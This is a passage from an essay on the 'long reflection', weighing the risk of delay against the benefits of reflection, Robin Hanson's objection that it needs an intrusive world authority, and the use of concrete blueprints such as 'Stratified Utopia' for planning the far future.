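Waiting helps only if people learn something worth knowing and keep the ability to act on it. Suppose that humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of choosing well if it decided now, and that reflection would raise this to 80 per cent. If each century carries a risk r of losing the choice altogether, n centuries of reflection are worthwhile only when

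0.8 · (1 − r)ⁿ > 0.5

At a risk of 1 per cent per century, this holds for about 4,600 years, less than half of MacAskill's 10,000. At 0.1 per cent, it holds for about 47,000 years. So a very long reflection makes sense only if people are already extremely safe.

Reducing the risk of catastrophe to almost nothing may require the same decisions that the long reflection was supposed to inform. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Long reflection*, attributes this objection to Stocker and Hanson. To become that safe, humanity would probably have had to decide already how to govern itself, whether to settle space and how far people may alter their own minds.

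Delay also harms the people who live through it. Popper complained that utopians keep postponing action until conditions improve, even though every generation has a claim to relief from avoidable suffering. He was defending piecemeal reform, but the complaint applies just as well to a generation that must leave large opportunities unused while philosophers finish their work. A period of reflection that allowed medicine and ordinary reform to continue would avoid much of this harm.

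### Hanson's stifling world authority

*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) is the best-known attack on the proposal, and *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reprints its main steps. Hanson argued that many small local choices are correlated and add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too difficult to reverse. For example, millions of people bought cars and moved to suburbs, and cities came to be built around the car without anyone voting for it. Preventing every change of this kind for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war.

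Hanson also doubted that such a regime would end. People who grew up in a static world of debate would come to see it as proper, perhaps even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to stop, and the debate might go on forever.

One commenter replied that most of human history was static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, so people might cope with a static society better than Hanson expected. Another thought the dispute was really about values, because Hanson didn't mind a future that contained little of what people value now. Hanson answered that he has values, and that the society of emulated workers he imagined probably contains more of what he values than today's world. He said he would prefer that society, even without constraints, to an eternal reflection.

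Hanson's objection is convincing against any attempt to stop all irreversible change, but much weaker against postponing a few large decisions. He accepts that people might slow change in limited areas for limited times. To delay the settlement of other stars, governments would have to control rocket launches but not people's cars or marriages. A twenty-year reflection would also need far less control than a thousand-year one. Keeping the list of postponed decisions short would be difficult, since AI could make many more decisions irreversible.

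### Whether there is a "we"

A reader of MacAskill's essay objected to his use of "we", writing that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, "we" would already have had it. This is a serious objection to any plan that needs everyone to agree on a destination. Agreement on a process is easier because each side can expect to do well under it. Rival parties accept elections for a similar reason, and Nozick made the same point about utopians, each of whom believes that good people will freely choose the society he or she favours.

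People accept elections only while they have some hope of winning, and a government or company far ahead in AI may see no reason to submit to a vote. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realise how bad they are, so they would have to correct their own flaws over a long period and might not succeed. If so, giving people time to reflect is not enough, because they could become more confident in their mistakes.

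### What blueprints are good for

Nozick noticed that groups who want to remake society often refuse to provide blueprints. He thought this was shrewd, because a vaguer picture makes it easier for each follower to assume that it is exactly what he wants. Process plans invite the same suspicion, because almost everyone favours keeping options open, but that agreement ends when somebody has to specify which options, for how long and at whose expense.

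Concrete plans are easier to criticise, which is a good reason to write them. *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed blueprint so far, and critics have disputed its growth rates and asked what happens if the agreement with China collapses. Nobody can check a goal as vague as "preserve optionality" in this way. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most positive visions, including the process plans, describe a desirable arrangement but skip the dangerous period in which people would have to build it.

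Even a right to leave needs a detailed plan before anyone can use it. Its designers have to decide who pays for travel, how much property people may take, whether any community has to admit them, and what happens to the saved copies of a digital mind that moves away. Popper approved of this kind of planning, which covers a single institution. Two groups could write rival plans and compare them.

Larger blueprints can also be useful, as long as nobody imposes them. In Nozick's framework, designers supply the communities and the filter tests them. "Stratified Utopia", a recent proposal, would divide the universe into nested shells. The inner shells, around Earth, would go to people who care about family, parties and sacred places, and the distant galaxies would go to people with more exotic aims, such as creating as much happiness as possible. Because the groups want different things, each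 could supposedly get about 99 per cent of what it wanted. The proposal is specific enough for a critic to say exactly where it might fail, for example if the people with exotic aims also wanted the Solar System.
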